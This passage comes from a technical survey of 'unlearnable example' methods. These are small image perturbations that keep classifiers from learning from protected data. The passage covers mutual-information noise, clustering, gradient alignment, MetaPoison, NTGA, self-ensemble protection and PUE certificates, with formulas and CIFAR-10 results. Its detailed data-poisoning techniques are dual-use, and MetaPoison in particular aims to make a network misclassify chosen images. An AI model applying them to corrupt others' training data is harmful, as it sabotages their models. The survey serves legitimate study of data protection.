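The noise also worked on networks unlike the surrogate, limiting a vision transformer to 15.51% accuracy and a two-layer fully connected network to 17.82%. The two-layer network is a demanding test because several other kinds of noise have little effect on it. Its accuracy was 56.15% with clean pictures, 55.78% with error-maximising noise and 48.75% with TUE.

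Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 adversarially on the different kinds of CIFAR-10 noise. The table gives clean test accuracy at several radii, with SEM, the input-guided method built for such trainers, as a comparison:

| Trainer's radius | Clean pictures (%) | EntF (%) | TUE (%) | MI-UE (%) | SEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.45 | 91.96 | 11.25 | 9.95 | 14.78 |
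| 2/255 | 91.95 | 81.38 | 91.70 | 17.39 | 19.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 77.95 | 89.29 | 31.79 | 29.77 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 76.84 | 86.07 | 45.55 | 86.82 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 75.72 | 84.10 | 70.56 | 85.99 |

TUE stops working at the smallest radius. MI-UE roughly matches SEM up to 4/255 and keeps much of its effect at 6/255, where SEM no longer works. At 8/255, the setting for which Wen and colleagues designed EntF, MI-UE does more damage than EntF. Making classes overlap is therefore not the only way to hurt an adversarially trained network. It is less clear why compacting works so well here, because MI-UE does not train its surrogate adversarially, a step that was essential for REM and SEM.

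### Does low mutual information explain the damage?

Zhu and colleagues began with a result that the shortcut explanation doesn't fully account for. Linear models trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still reached more than 30% accuracy on clean pictures, while deep networks fell to about 10%. If the noise worked only by adding a simple linear pattern, linear models should suffer at least as much as deep networks. AR had already shown that effective noise need not be linearly separable.

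They propose that unlearnable data works by reducing mutual information. Let *Z* be the features that the trainer's network computes for a clean picture, and *Z′* those for its altered version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z)$$

The entropy *H(Z′)* measures how uncertain the altered picture's features are, and *H(Z′|Z)* measures how uncertain they remain once the clean picture's features are known. The mutual information between the two sets of features is zero if they are independent.

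Low mutual information should go with poor accuracy, because a network that fits the altered pictures can predict the label from *Z′*. The clean features *Z* therefore cannot contain more information about the label than they contain about *Z′*. High mutual information does not guarantee good accuracy, since error-maximising noise can leave real class features in place and attach them to the wrong labels.

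This quantity is hard to estimate for long feature vectors, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto single directions and used histograms. On CIFAR-10 they obtained 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for EM, 0.609 for TUE and 0.497 for MI-UE. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information was 0.78. Random noise reduces both the least and MI-UE reduces both the most, which raises the correlation. Among the other eight methods, it is only 0.57. AR, for example, has the second-lowest mutual information (0.562) but allows 17.41% accuracy, more than several methods with higher mutual information.

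A test of the network's features also suggests that low mutual information with the altered picture does not mean a network has learned little. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer on clean pictures and found far more useful features in networks trained on TAP or AR than in those trained on class-wise EM. Yet Zhu and colleagues measured lower mutual information for AR and for error-maximising noise than for EM. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the first used the best network saved during training and the two may have used different kinds of EM noise.

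Deliberately changing mutual information provides better evidence. Zhu and colleagues added a second network to estimate it, then optimised the noise to lower this estimate as well as to meet its usual objective. Accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% under EM and from 11.21% to 10.01% under error-maximising noise. Measured mutual information also fell in both cases.

MI-UE itself does not estimate mutual information, because such estimates are hard to optimise. It relies on a theorem that bounds mutual information from above, under the assumption that the altered features of each class nearly follow a Gaussian distribution. The part of the bound that the protector tries to lower is

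$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y$$

where Σ_Y is the covariance of the features in class *Y*. Its determinant shrinks as the class becomes tighter, which is the argument for compacting.

The argument treats *H(Z′|Z)* as constant, which is doubtful because the protector keeps changing the images that determine it. If all features of the altered images shrank to half their size, the covariance would shrink, but both entropies would fall by the same amount, leaving the mutual information unchanged. MI-UE's main term uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of the feature vectors, so the protector cannot satisfy it by shrinking them. The theorem therefore helps motivate the method but only weakly justifies it, and the evidence for compacting comes from the measured accuracies.

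Zhu and colleagues also found that both mutual information and accuracy fall further in deeper networks. A linear model has no feature extractor, so it works directly on the images, which a change of 8/255 can hardly alter. A deep network can amplify the same change from layer to layer. But MI-UE's success against a two-layer network suggests that being shallow protects a network less than results from older methods had indicated.

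### Unlearnable Clusters: grouping pictures without labels

EntF, TUE and MI-UE need labels to decide which pictures to move together or apart. *Unlearnable Clusters* avoids labels by moving groups of similar pictures towards the centres of wrong groups. It extracts features with a pretrained ResNet-50 or CLIP and groups them with K-means, which assigns each feature vector to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps. The protector then shuffles the centres so that each group's target is another group's centre, and trains one generator per group to turn random numbers into a perturbation shared by the group's pictures.

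With *Cₖ* for the *k*-th group, μ for the centres, π for the shuffling and *z* for the random numbers, the generator *Gₖ* solves

$$\min_{G_k}\sum_{x\in C_k} d\big(\varphi(x+G_k(z)),\ \mu_{\pi(k)}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|G_k(z)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where *d* is a distance between features. This neither entangles the groups nor makes them tighter on purpose. It exchanges their places, which resembles TAP's pairing of classes, except that TAP chooses the wrong class by its label and a generator aims at a wrong position.

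The shared pattern can act as a shortcut for any set of labels that follows the groups reasonably well. If most pictures in a group show cats, its pattern predicts "cat", "pet" and "animal". It should work less well for labels that cut across the groups, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors. The choice of extractor matters because it determines which pictures count as similar. *Unlearnable Clusters* uses CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures of many kinds, to make the noise work on a wider range of data.

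The method uses a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, so its results are not directly comparable with those of MI-UE or TUE. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of unbounded perturbation in their text but correctly list it as bounded in their table. Besides this method, 14A is the only image-classification defence they list as working without labels, and its class is disputed.

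Noise made without labels can fail against some trainers. The contrastive-only noise in the TUE experiments needed no labels either, but it barely affected ordinary training. The difference is probably that each group in *Unlearnable Clusters* shares one pattern, which a trainer's labels can match even though the protector never knew those labels.

### Noise with natural content

Most of the perturbations so far look like coloured static or regular texture when enlarged. Two methods instead use content that resembles parts of natural pictures. The older one is Deep Hiding, from 2024. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hiding chosen semantic patterns (ones with recognisable content) inside clean pictures. An invertible neural network, whose calculation can run backwards, blends the two so that the hidden content is hard to see.

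Li and colleagues list Deep Hiding as a bounded method that uses labels and a surrogate and withstands countermeasures. Its robustness is plausible because a hidden shape has broad outlines as well as fine detail, so blurring or compressing the image to remove it risks removing parts of the real object too.

Wang and colleagues addressed a different case, in which the trainer starts from a pretrained network and freezes its first layers. The older methods they tested lost much of their effect in this setting. With the first two of ResNet-18's four blocks frozen, a model trained on CIFAR-10 data protected by AR still reached 79.27% accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on natural photographs, which teaches the early layers to pass on the structure of real objects. Noise without such structure gets through only weakly, and frozen layers cannot adapt to it.

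Wang and colleagues found that making the noise with pretrained weights helped when the trainer used the same weights, but the noise transferred poorly to networks with other pretrained weights. A protector rarely knows which pretrained network a trainer will download.

Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) compares internal features at different depths. A reference network provides features with natural content, and an adversarial constraint makes the altered picture's shallow-layer features match that content. The perturbation then has to act on whole feature channels, each the output of one filter, and has its main effect in the deeper layers. The early layers should process it as part of the scene and pass it on.

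EntF and MI-UE arrange images by class near the end of the network, while SSC first has to get its noise past the shallow layers. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), SSC protected the data better than older methods across several ways of training. These included training with frozen shallow layers and with SF-Pretrain, a form of pretraining that makes a network concentrate on semantic content and so filters out ordinary noise even more strongly.

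If Wang and colleagues' explanation is correct, noise that passes as natural content should also survive other filters that keep such content. But this noise is harder to make, because it must resemble something real in the early layers and still mislead the later ones, within a budget that keeps it faint.

### What the extra choices cost

Feature distances give the protector more freedom than a task loss but require more decisions. EntF needs class centres and a reference network with a suitable radius. TUE needs a contrastive algorithm and the weight λ, and *Unlearnable Clusters* needs a number of groups and a separate generator for each. MI-UE seems the least sensitive of these methods, since any ζ from 0 to 1 gave about 10% accuracy in its CIFAR-10 tests.

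MI-UE requires a moderate amount of computation. Generating its noise for CIFAR-10 took about 3.6 hours, roughly one and a half times as long as EM in the same experiments. Stopping after 50 of the 100 rounds gave 10.25% accuracy and stopping after 20 gave 15.39%, so stopping early weakens the protection only a little. EntF requires more computation because it uses an adversarially trained reference network.

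MI-UE gives little protection against a trainer who cleans the pictures first. JPEG compression at quality 30 brought accuracy back to 84.99%, compared with 88.17% for clean pictures after the same compression. AVATAR, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove perturbations, brought it to 86.18%, three points below its result on clean pictures. The projection that easily removed LSP and class-wise EM failed against MI-UE, leaving accuracy at 19.29%, but a trainer who tries several methods will find a better one.

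## Parameter guidance through gradients and the course of training

In parameter guidance, the protector calculates how the trainer's weights would respond to a changed picture, over one update or a longer stretch of training, and chooses the change so that this response harms the trainer's model. Latent guidance moves the picture's features without calculating this response. Parameter guidance is closer to the original two-level problem, in which the trained weights depend on δ, but it takes more computation and requires an assumption about how the trainer's network will develop.

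### Differentiating twice

For the small network with 174,128 weights, an altered picture produces the weight gradient

$$g(\delta)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)$$

which is a list of 174,128 slopes. Suppose the protector wants to lower a quantity Φ that depends on this list, such as its length. The slopes of Φ with respect to the pixels are

$$\nabla_\delta\Phi=M^{\top}\,\nabla_g\Phi,\qquad M=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

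Each entry of *M* is a mixed second derivative. It gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes with one pixel value. In the earlier two-pixel example, with two score weights, *M* has only four entries:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-0.45&-0.05\\ 0.10&-1.10\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight gradient there was (−0.5, −1), which has the direction (−0.447, −0.894). Multiplying *M*ᵀ by this direction gives 0.112 and 1.006, the two slopes that determined the parameter-guided step.

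For the small network, *M* has about 535 million entries per picture, which would take up more than two gigabytes. Software avoids storing them by backpropagating a second time, through the calculation that produced *g*. It still has to keep the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass, so each step on δ takes more time and memory than computing an ordinary pixel gradient.

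Yuan and Wu (2021) note in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that calculating gradients through many training steps easily becomes intractable. The attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) was designed to use second-order information efficiently, but it still required heavy computation for deep networks such as ResNet and for datasets as large as ImageNet.

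### TensorClog: making the gradient vanish

TensorClog uses the simplest of these quantities, the length of the weight gradient:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\big\|$$

Its designers developed it for transfer learning, where the trainer takes a pretrained feature extractor, freezes it and trains only a new final layer. The gradient for that layer has a simple form. With *h* for the features, *p* for the predicted probabilities and *y* for the correct label written as a list of zeros and a single one, its length is

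$$\|\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\|=\|p-y\|\cdot\|h\|$$

The protector can shrink the gradient by making the prediction more accurate, as error-minimising noise does, or by making the features smaller. Smaller features slow training without giving the network a shortcut to the label.

According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), TensorClog raised the training loss by 300% and the test error by 272%. An error rate of 10% would become about 37%. The altered pictures scored 0.9905 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. To get these results, the protector had to know the training pictures and their labels, the architecture, the pretrained weights, how the trainer initialises the new layer and the layer's actual starting values. Without all of this information, the effect was much weaker. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*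 describes the method as only mildly successful even under these ideal conditions.

While developing gradient alignment, Fowl and colleagues tested the objective on networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 84.24% accuracy when trained on the perturbed images, compared with 90.52% for random noise and 93.16% for clean images. The method probably failed largely because a new network starts from different weights, where the gradient need not be small. A trainer could also compensate for uniformly small gradients by taking larger steps. The high training loss would make it clear that something was wrong, whereas a network trained on error-minimising noise appears to learn well.

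### Gradient alignment: a harmful direction

Gradient alignment leaves the size of the update alone and changes its direction. As described earlier, the protector compares the gradient from the altered pictures with the gradient of a reversed loss on the clean ones. If *S* is the clean training set and *S* + δ the altered one, the protector minimises

$$\mathcal{A}(\delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'(S;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S+\delta;\theta)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'(S;\theta)\big\|\ \big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S+\delta;\theta)\big\|}$$

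The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so 𝒜 is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The reversed loss for one picture is

$$\mathcal{L}'=-\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct class. It is 2.30 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.22 at *p* = 0.2, so lowering it makes the network worse.

When the trainer takes a small step of size η on the altered pictures, the reversed loss on the clean ones changes approximately as follows:

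$$\mathcal{L}'(\theta-\eta\,g)\approx\mathcal{L}'(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}',\,g\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the last product is positive, and the trainer lowers the reversed loss while trying to lower the ordinary one.

The reversed loss also suits a trained surrogate better than cross-entropy with its sign flipped does. At *p* = 0.99, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is only −0.01, while the slope of the reversed loss is 0.99. With the reversed loss, images that the surrogate already classifies well still contribute to the harmful direction.

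The protector computes the gradient of the reversed loss once and keeps it fixed, so only the gradient from the altered pictures requires mixed derivatives. Fowl and colleagues took 240 signed steps from each of eight random starting points, 1,920 in total, and kept the best result. Each step takes more computation than one that needs only an ordinary pixel gradient.

The idea came from *Witches' Brew* (2020), which used gradient matching to make a network misclassify chosen pictures. In discussing earlier research, the paper notes that gradient alignment often carries over to other weights and even other architectures. This matters because the protector aligns the gradients only at the weights of one trained network, while the trainer starts from different weights.

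On CIFAR-10, gradient alignment reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.83% and 44.82% in two comparisons that used Fowl and colleagues' own training procedure. With an independent, widely used procedure, ResNet-18 reached 55.34%, and four other networks reached between 48.27% and 55.49%. The effect therefore transfers to some extent, but it depends considerably on the training procedure. On the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58% at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and to 27.49% at 16/255.

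Fowl and colleagues also adapted the method for companies that release pictures continuously. If the protector treats the denominator of the cosine as a constant, the objective becomes a sum with one term for each picture, so the protector can alter each picture independently. With only 10% of the data used to train the surrogate and estimate the harmful direction, this version still reduced accuracy to 36.42%. With 5%, accuracy was 59.59%.

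### MetaPoison: looking two updates ahead

Gradient alignment considers one update at fixed weights. *MetaPoison* simulates two updates and measures the damage afterwards:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta_1)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\beta\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_2)$$

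Here 𝓛_adv is small when the network assigns the wrong label y_adv to a chosen test picture *x*ₜ. The test picture is not changed, so δ can affect this loss only by changing the weights.

With a single simulated update, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)=-\alpha\,M^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$$

This is the gradient-alignment step with ∇θ𝓛_adv as the harmful direction and unnormalized gradients. The second update differs from gradient alignment because its gradient depends on where the first update moved the weights.

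*MetaPoison* simulates only two training updates, far fewer than a full training run, and gives several reasons for this choice. Under mild conditions, the error from cutting the simulation short falls exponentially with the number of updates, while numerical errors build up as updates are added. A long simulation also overfits the perturbation to one set of starting weights. Earlier attempts that followed between 60 and 200 updates had failed on deep networks.

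The 24 surrogates at different stages of training compensate for the short lookahead. Updating δ 60 times with these surrogates takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per altered image. The perturbations also worked on models trained through Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose training procedure the researchers did not know.

*MetaPoison* targets a single test picture, so accuracy on the others stayed normal. Repeating the attack for every test picture would be impractical. Fowl and colleagues point out that attacks of this kind sometimes alter up to 10% of the training set to make a network misclassify one picture.

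### NTGA: a formula in place of training

Yuan and Wu avoid simulating the updates. Their method, the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA), predicts with a formula what a very wide network would have learned after a given amount of training. The formula uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares two pictures through their weight gradients:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0)$$

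The gradients are of the network's output, and θ₀ denotes the random starting weights. A training step on one picture strongly changes the output for the other when the kernel value is large, and has no immediate effect on it when the value is zero.

Let *K*ₙₙ contain the kernel values between all pairs of altered training pictures, and *K*ₘₙ those between clean validation pictures and altered training pictures. Yuan and Wu give the average prediction for the validation pictures after training time *t* as

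$$\bar f(X_m;t)=K_{mn}K_{nn}^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\right)Y_n$$

where *Y*ₙ contains the training labels and η is the step size. The protector then chooses δ to make these predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\bar f(X_m;t),\,Y_m\big)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is one training picture and one validation picture, both with the label 1. The training picture's kernel value is 2 with itself and 1 with the validation picture, and ηt = 0.5. The prediction for the validation picture is then ½(1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 with longer training. If the protector alters the training picture until its kernel value with the validation picture is 0, the prediction stays at 0 however long training lasts.

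The formula holds for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. At infinite width, each weight moves so little during training that a first-order approximation around the starting weights describes the whole process. The kernel then depends only on the network's design and, as *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains, stays constant when training uses infinitesimally small steps. Ordinary networks have finite width and usually train with larger steps and cross-entropy, so for them the formula is an approximation.

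The protector no longer has to backpropagate through training steps, but must differentiate through the inverse and the exponential of *K*ₙₙ. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Yuan and Wu therefore divide the data into blocks of 4,000 images, each with a matrix of 16 million entries, and alter each block separately.

NTGA protects pictures much better when it perturbs them in large blocks. With a fully connected surrogate, ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy when Yuan and Wu optimised each picture alone, 80.34% with blocks of 100 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. The pictures in a block evidently protect one another, so NTGA is a poor choice for someone who releases pictures one at a time.

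The time *t* determines when during training the damage should occur. The next table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for noise made with a convolutional surrogate:

| Training time *t* in the formula | ResNet-18 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | Fully connected network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 91.92 | 92.71 | 49.57 |
| 1 | 34.74 | 43.54 | 28.84 |
| 8 | 33.29 | 37.79 | 28.81 |
| 512 | 44.75 | 50.17 | 26.51 |
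| 4,096 | 52.51 | 59.57 | 25.20 |
| Unlimited | 81.45 | 83.16 | 33.50 |

Yuan and Wu suggest that convolutional networks learn from images more efficiently, so noise aimed at a late stage of training takes effect too late. In their simulations, noise made for unlimited training worked best after about a million steps, but trainers stop much earlier. A small *t* also produces smoother, simpler patterns.

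On two ImageNet classes, NTGA reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy from 98.40% to 72.80% at best, far above the 50% expected from guessing, even with a perturbation budget about three times the usual one.

In later tests, NTGA protected data less well than several simpler methods. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on protected CIFAR-10 data. Its accuracy was 55.32% with NTGA, 30.76% with error-minimising noise and 76.56% with error-maximising noise. With adversarial training at 4/255, a VGG-19 network reached 83.41% on NTGA data, close to the roughly 85% it reaches on clean data.

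They also fitted a linear model directly to the altered training images. It classified 99.79% of the NTGA images correctly, compared with 48.04% of clean ones, so NTGA's elaborate objective produces a pattern that a very simple model can learn. A trainer can exploit this with the projection of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy on NTGA data from 40.78% to 82.21%.

### Self-Ensemble Protection: snapshots of one training run

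A network's state at several points in training also contains information about its course, and using it doesn't require a formula for the weights. In *Self-Ensemble Protection* (SEP), Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) train one ResNet-18 on clean pictures for 120 epochs and save copies at regular intervals. They then look for perturbations that push all these checkpoints towards a wrong class. In the basic version, the gradient for updating the picture is

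$$G_{\text{SEP}}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f^{k}(x),\,g(y)\big)$$

where *f*ᵏ is the *k*-th checkpoint, *n* is the number of checkpoints and g(y) is the wrong label. These are ordinary pixel gradients, so the protector needs no mixed derivatives.

Chen and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single training run differ enough to be worth combining. The checkpoints' pixel gradients are nearly at right angles, about as different as those of networks with different architectures. They argue that a picture no checkpoint recognises has features that normal training ignores, and that a network trained on such pictures will in turn ignore normal pictures.

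The final version replaces cross-entropy with the distance between the picture's features and the average features of the wrong class, calculated at each checkpoint. It also uses a technique called variance reduction, which keeps differences between checkpoints from making the updates erratic. The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255:

| Source of the perturbation | Networks trained | ResNet-18 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
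|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise from one finished network | 1 | 41.35 | 52.22 | 43.28 |
| Ensemble of 30 separately trained networks | 30 | 16.32 | 29.19 | 16.74 |
| 30 checkpoints (basic SEP) | 1 | 19.92 | 28.12 | 18.07 |
| 30 checkpoints, feature distance | 1 | 16.91 | 26.82 | 16.88 |
| 15 checkpoints, feature distance, variance reduction | 1 | 14.68 | 23.66 | 15.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from using checkpoints at all. Using them lowers accuracy almost as much as using 30 separate networks, with a thirtieth of the training. Increasing the number of checkpoints from 30 to 120 did not reliably lower accuracy further.

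SEP's advantage is largest when the perturbation budget is small. At the usual budget of 8/255, SEP reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 4.73%, compared with 6.25% for error-maximising noise. Adversarial training with a radius equal to the budget brought accuracy back to 82.51%.

### What remains after deleting the task loss

TensorClog easily passes the deletion test because the norm of a weight gradient guides its perturbation. Gradient alignment is parameter-guided for the reason given earlier.

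The test should delete the task loss only where the protector measures it on an altered picture. Deleting every task loss would leave nothing of *MetaPoison* or NTGA, since both optimise the value of a loss. They measure this loss on clean pictures, which δ does not change, so the perturbation affects it only through what the network learns from the altered pictures. Under the narrower test, both methods remain parameter-guided.

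NTGA is better described as parameter-guided than latent-guided, because its kernel compares weight gradients and its formula describes the course of training. The case is less clear than for *MetaPoison*, since NTGA never uses the weights of a particular network and its kernel measures similarity between pictures, which resembles latent guidance.

SEP is parameter-guided only in a loose sense. Its checkpoints record how the weights moved during training on clean images, but the protector doesn't calculate how the altered images would move them. Under the test, the basic version is input-guided and the final version is latent-guided. The course of training determines only which surrogates the protector uses. This doesn't change SEP's class, just as adversarial training of the surrogate doesn't change REM's.

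Li and colleagues list none of these five methods as parameter-guided, although gradient alignment fits their verbal description of that category very well. Zhang and colleagues place TensorClog, *MetaPoison* and NTGA with the error-maximising methods because they classify methods by their effect on the error, not by the information that guides the perturbation.

### Better aim, uncertain path

In principle, the main advantage of parameter guidance is that the objective can include the damage to clean accuracy. Error-minimising noise drops this part of the two-level problem, while gradient alignment and NTGA keep an approximation of it. The protector can also choose in which direction or at what stage training should go wrong.

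In practice, this has not led to stronger protection. Error-maximising noise, which Fowl and colleagues introduced later the same year, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy far more than gradient alignment did at the same budget. In experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, class-wise error-minimising noise and TAP each protected the data much better than NTGA.

The approximations are a likely reason, because the trainer's model may follow a different path from the beginning. Input-guided noise also comes from a surrogate, but an easily learned pattern can work without an accurate prediction of the weights.

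The other drawback is computation time. Yuan and Wu needed about five hours to make NTGA noise for CIFAR-10, while DeepConfuse, an earlier method that trains a noise generator alongside a classifier, took five to seven days. But Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a comparison in which NTGA took 5.2 hours and error-maximising noise took about half an hour.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest strengthening NTGA with an adversarially trained surrogate, as in REM. NTGA has no surrogate that the protector could simply retrain, so this would require a different formula. The current formula describes ordinary training on fixed images, whereas adversarial training changes the images as the weights change.

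## Parameter guidance through changes to the weights

Gradient alignment, *MetaPoison* and NTGA try to predict how the trainer's weights will develop. Other methods instead assume that the trainer's weights will differ somewhat from the surrogate's, and look for perturbations that still work after the weights have changed.

### Recovering accuracy with a small change

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, began with a weakness of error-minimising noise (EM). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise, which left it at about 10% clean test accuracy. They then continued training on a few clean pictures, but pulled the weights back whenever their total distance from the starting point exceeded a limit η:

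$$\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta\|_2\le\eta$$

With 5% to 10% of the clean training set, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Most of the recovery took place within a distance of 1. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each weight by only 0.0003.

The recovered accuracy is unremarkable, since training on 10% of the clean pictures alone can give a similar result. Surprisingly, weights that classify clean pictures well lie very close to weights that fail on them. This could also help a trainer in federated learning, where several parties improve a shared model by sending weights to a server, because a server that rejects unusual weights might still accept such a small change.

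### PUE: noise on the surrogate's weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a method called Provably Unlearnable Examples, or PUE. It keeps EM's alternating minimisation but adds random noise ω to the surrogate's weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+\omega),\,y_i)$$

PUE adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight of a single surrogate network. The data perturbation has to keep the average loss low over many noisy copies of this surrogate, so it cannot depend on one exact set of weights. *MetaPoison* uses many surrogates for a similar reason.

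The protector averages over 100 noisy copies when updating the surrogate and over 10 when updating the perturbation. It adds noise only after the surrogate's error on the altered images falls below 50%, then increases the noise in steps of 0.05 up to σ = 0.25. Wang and colleagues used class-wise patterns throughout because training with sample-wise ones did not converge well.

Under the deletion test, PUE is input-guided, since δ depends only on the task loss on the altered image. The weight noise determines which surrogates are used to compute that loss, much as the checkpoints do in SEP. PUE is parameter-guided only in the looser sense that it is designed around changes to the weights.

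### The certificate, step by step

PUE comes with a certificate called (q, η)-learnability, which can also be calculated for data protected by other methods. Let A(θ) be the clean test accuracy of a network with weights θ. Ideally, a protector would know the highest A(θ) that any trainer could reach with the altered data, but nobody can search all possible weights. The certificate therefore considers random networks around a surrogate:

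1. The protector trains a surrogate on the altered pictures, with noise on its weights. Its final weights are θ̂.
2. The protector adds new normal noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights and measures the accuracy on clean test pictures. It does this 1,000 times.
3. It sorts the 1,000 accuracies and reads off a high quantile.

For q = 0.9, the quantile h_q(θ̂) is the accuracy that 90% of the noisy networks do not exceed. This quantile is computed for noise centred on the surrogate, but the certificate should also hold when the centre moves by some *v* of length at most η.

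Such a move can change probabilities only so much, because the two normal distributions overlap. If an event has probability *p* around θ̂, its probability around θ̂ + *v* is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\eta/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. To be sure of keeping probability *q* after the move, the protector has to start from a higher one:

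$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

Applied to the event "the accuracy is at most h_q̄(θ̂)", this gives

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\ \le\ h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta)\qquad\text{for every } \|v\|_2\le\eta$$

The right-hand side is the (q, η)-learnability. For example, with q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Adding η/σ = 1.25 gives 2.53, so q̄ = Φ(2.53) = 0.994, and the protector uses the 99.4th percentile instead of the 90th.

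Because 1,000 draws only estimate this percentile, the protector chooses a slightly higher rank to be 99% confident of not underestimating it. In this example, that is the second-highest of the 1,000 accuracies. With 1,000 draws and q = 0.9, η can be at most about 1.3σ. Above that, no rank is high enough and the procedure gives no answer.

### Which networks the bound covers

Under the certificate, a network drawn from a normal distribution centred anywhere within η of the surrogate has clean accuracy within the bound with a probability of at least 0.9. Some networks within η may still fall outside the bound.

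Noise of 0.25 on each of 11 million weights moves a network by a total distance of about 830, whereas the recovery described above mostly needed a distance of 1 or less. A random draw will almost never land that close to the surrogate. Fine-tuning also searches for weights that work well instead of drawing them at random, so it can find the exceptions that the certificate allows.

The bound does not limit recovery by small weight changes, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. A true upper bound for all nearby networks could not be lower than the accuracy of the network at the centre. In their own results, however, one surrogate trained with EM and without weight noise had a clean accuracy of 14.68%, while its certified bound for a very small η was only 10.41%, once an adjustment explained below is removed. The bound was this low because the weight noise had damaged the surrogate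 until it was guessing.

Wang and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on PUE data from different random starts, to see whether separate training runs would stay inside the certified region. The differences between the networks' weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues consider small enough. Over 11 million weights, however, this adds up to a distance of about 33, far more than the largest certified η of 1. It is also far less than 830, so these networks do not look like typical random draws either.

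The certificate doesn't cover weights outside the certified region. But it does concern accuracy on clean images, whereas the guarantee in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* concerns the altered ones.

### Certified and measured accuracy

To compare PUE with EM and OPS, Wang and colleagues trained new surrogates with weight noise on the finished CIFAR-10 data. Their published bounds contain an adjustment that shifts each result as if all the surrogates had started with the same accuracy. This makes it easier to see how much accuracy the weight noise can uncover, but a protector who wants an upper limit needs the unshifted values. The table gives both, for q = 0.9:

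| Protection | Published bound, η = 0.3 (%) | Without the shift (%) | Published bound, η = 1 (%) | Without the shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 13.20 | 13.20 | 13.43 | 13.43 |
| EM | 13.43 | 12.49 | 14.33 | 13.39 |
| OPS | 13.38 | 13.66 | 13.65 | 13.93 |

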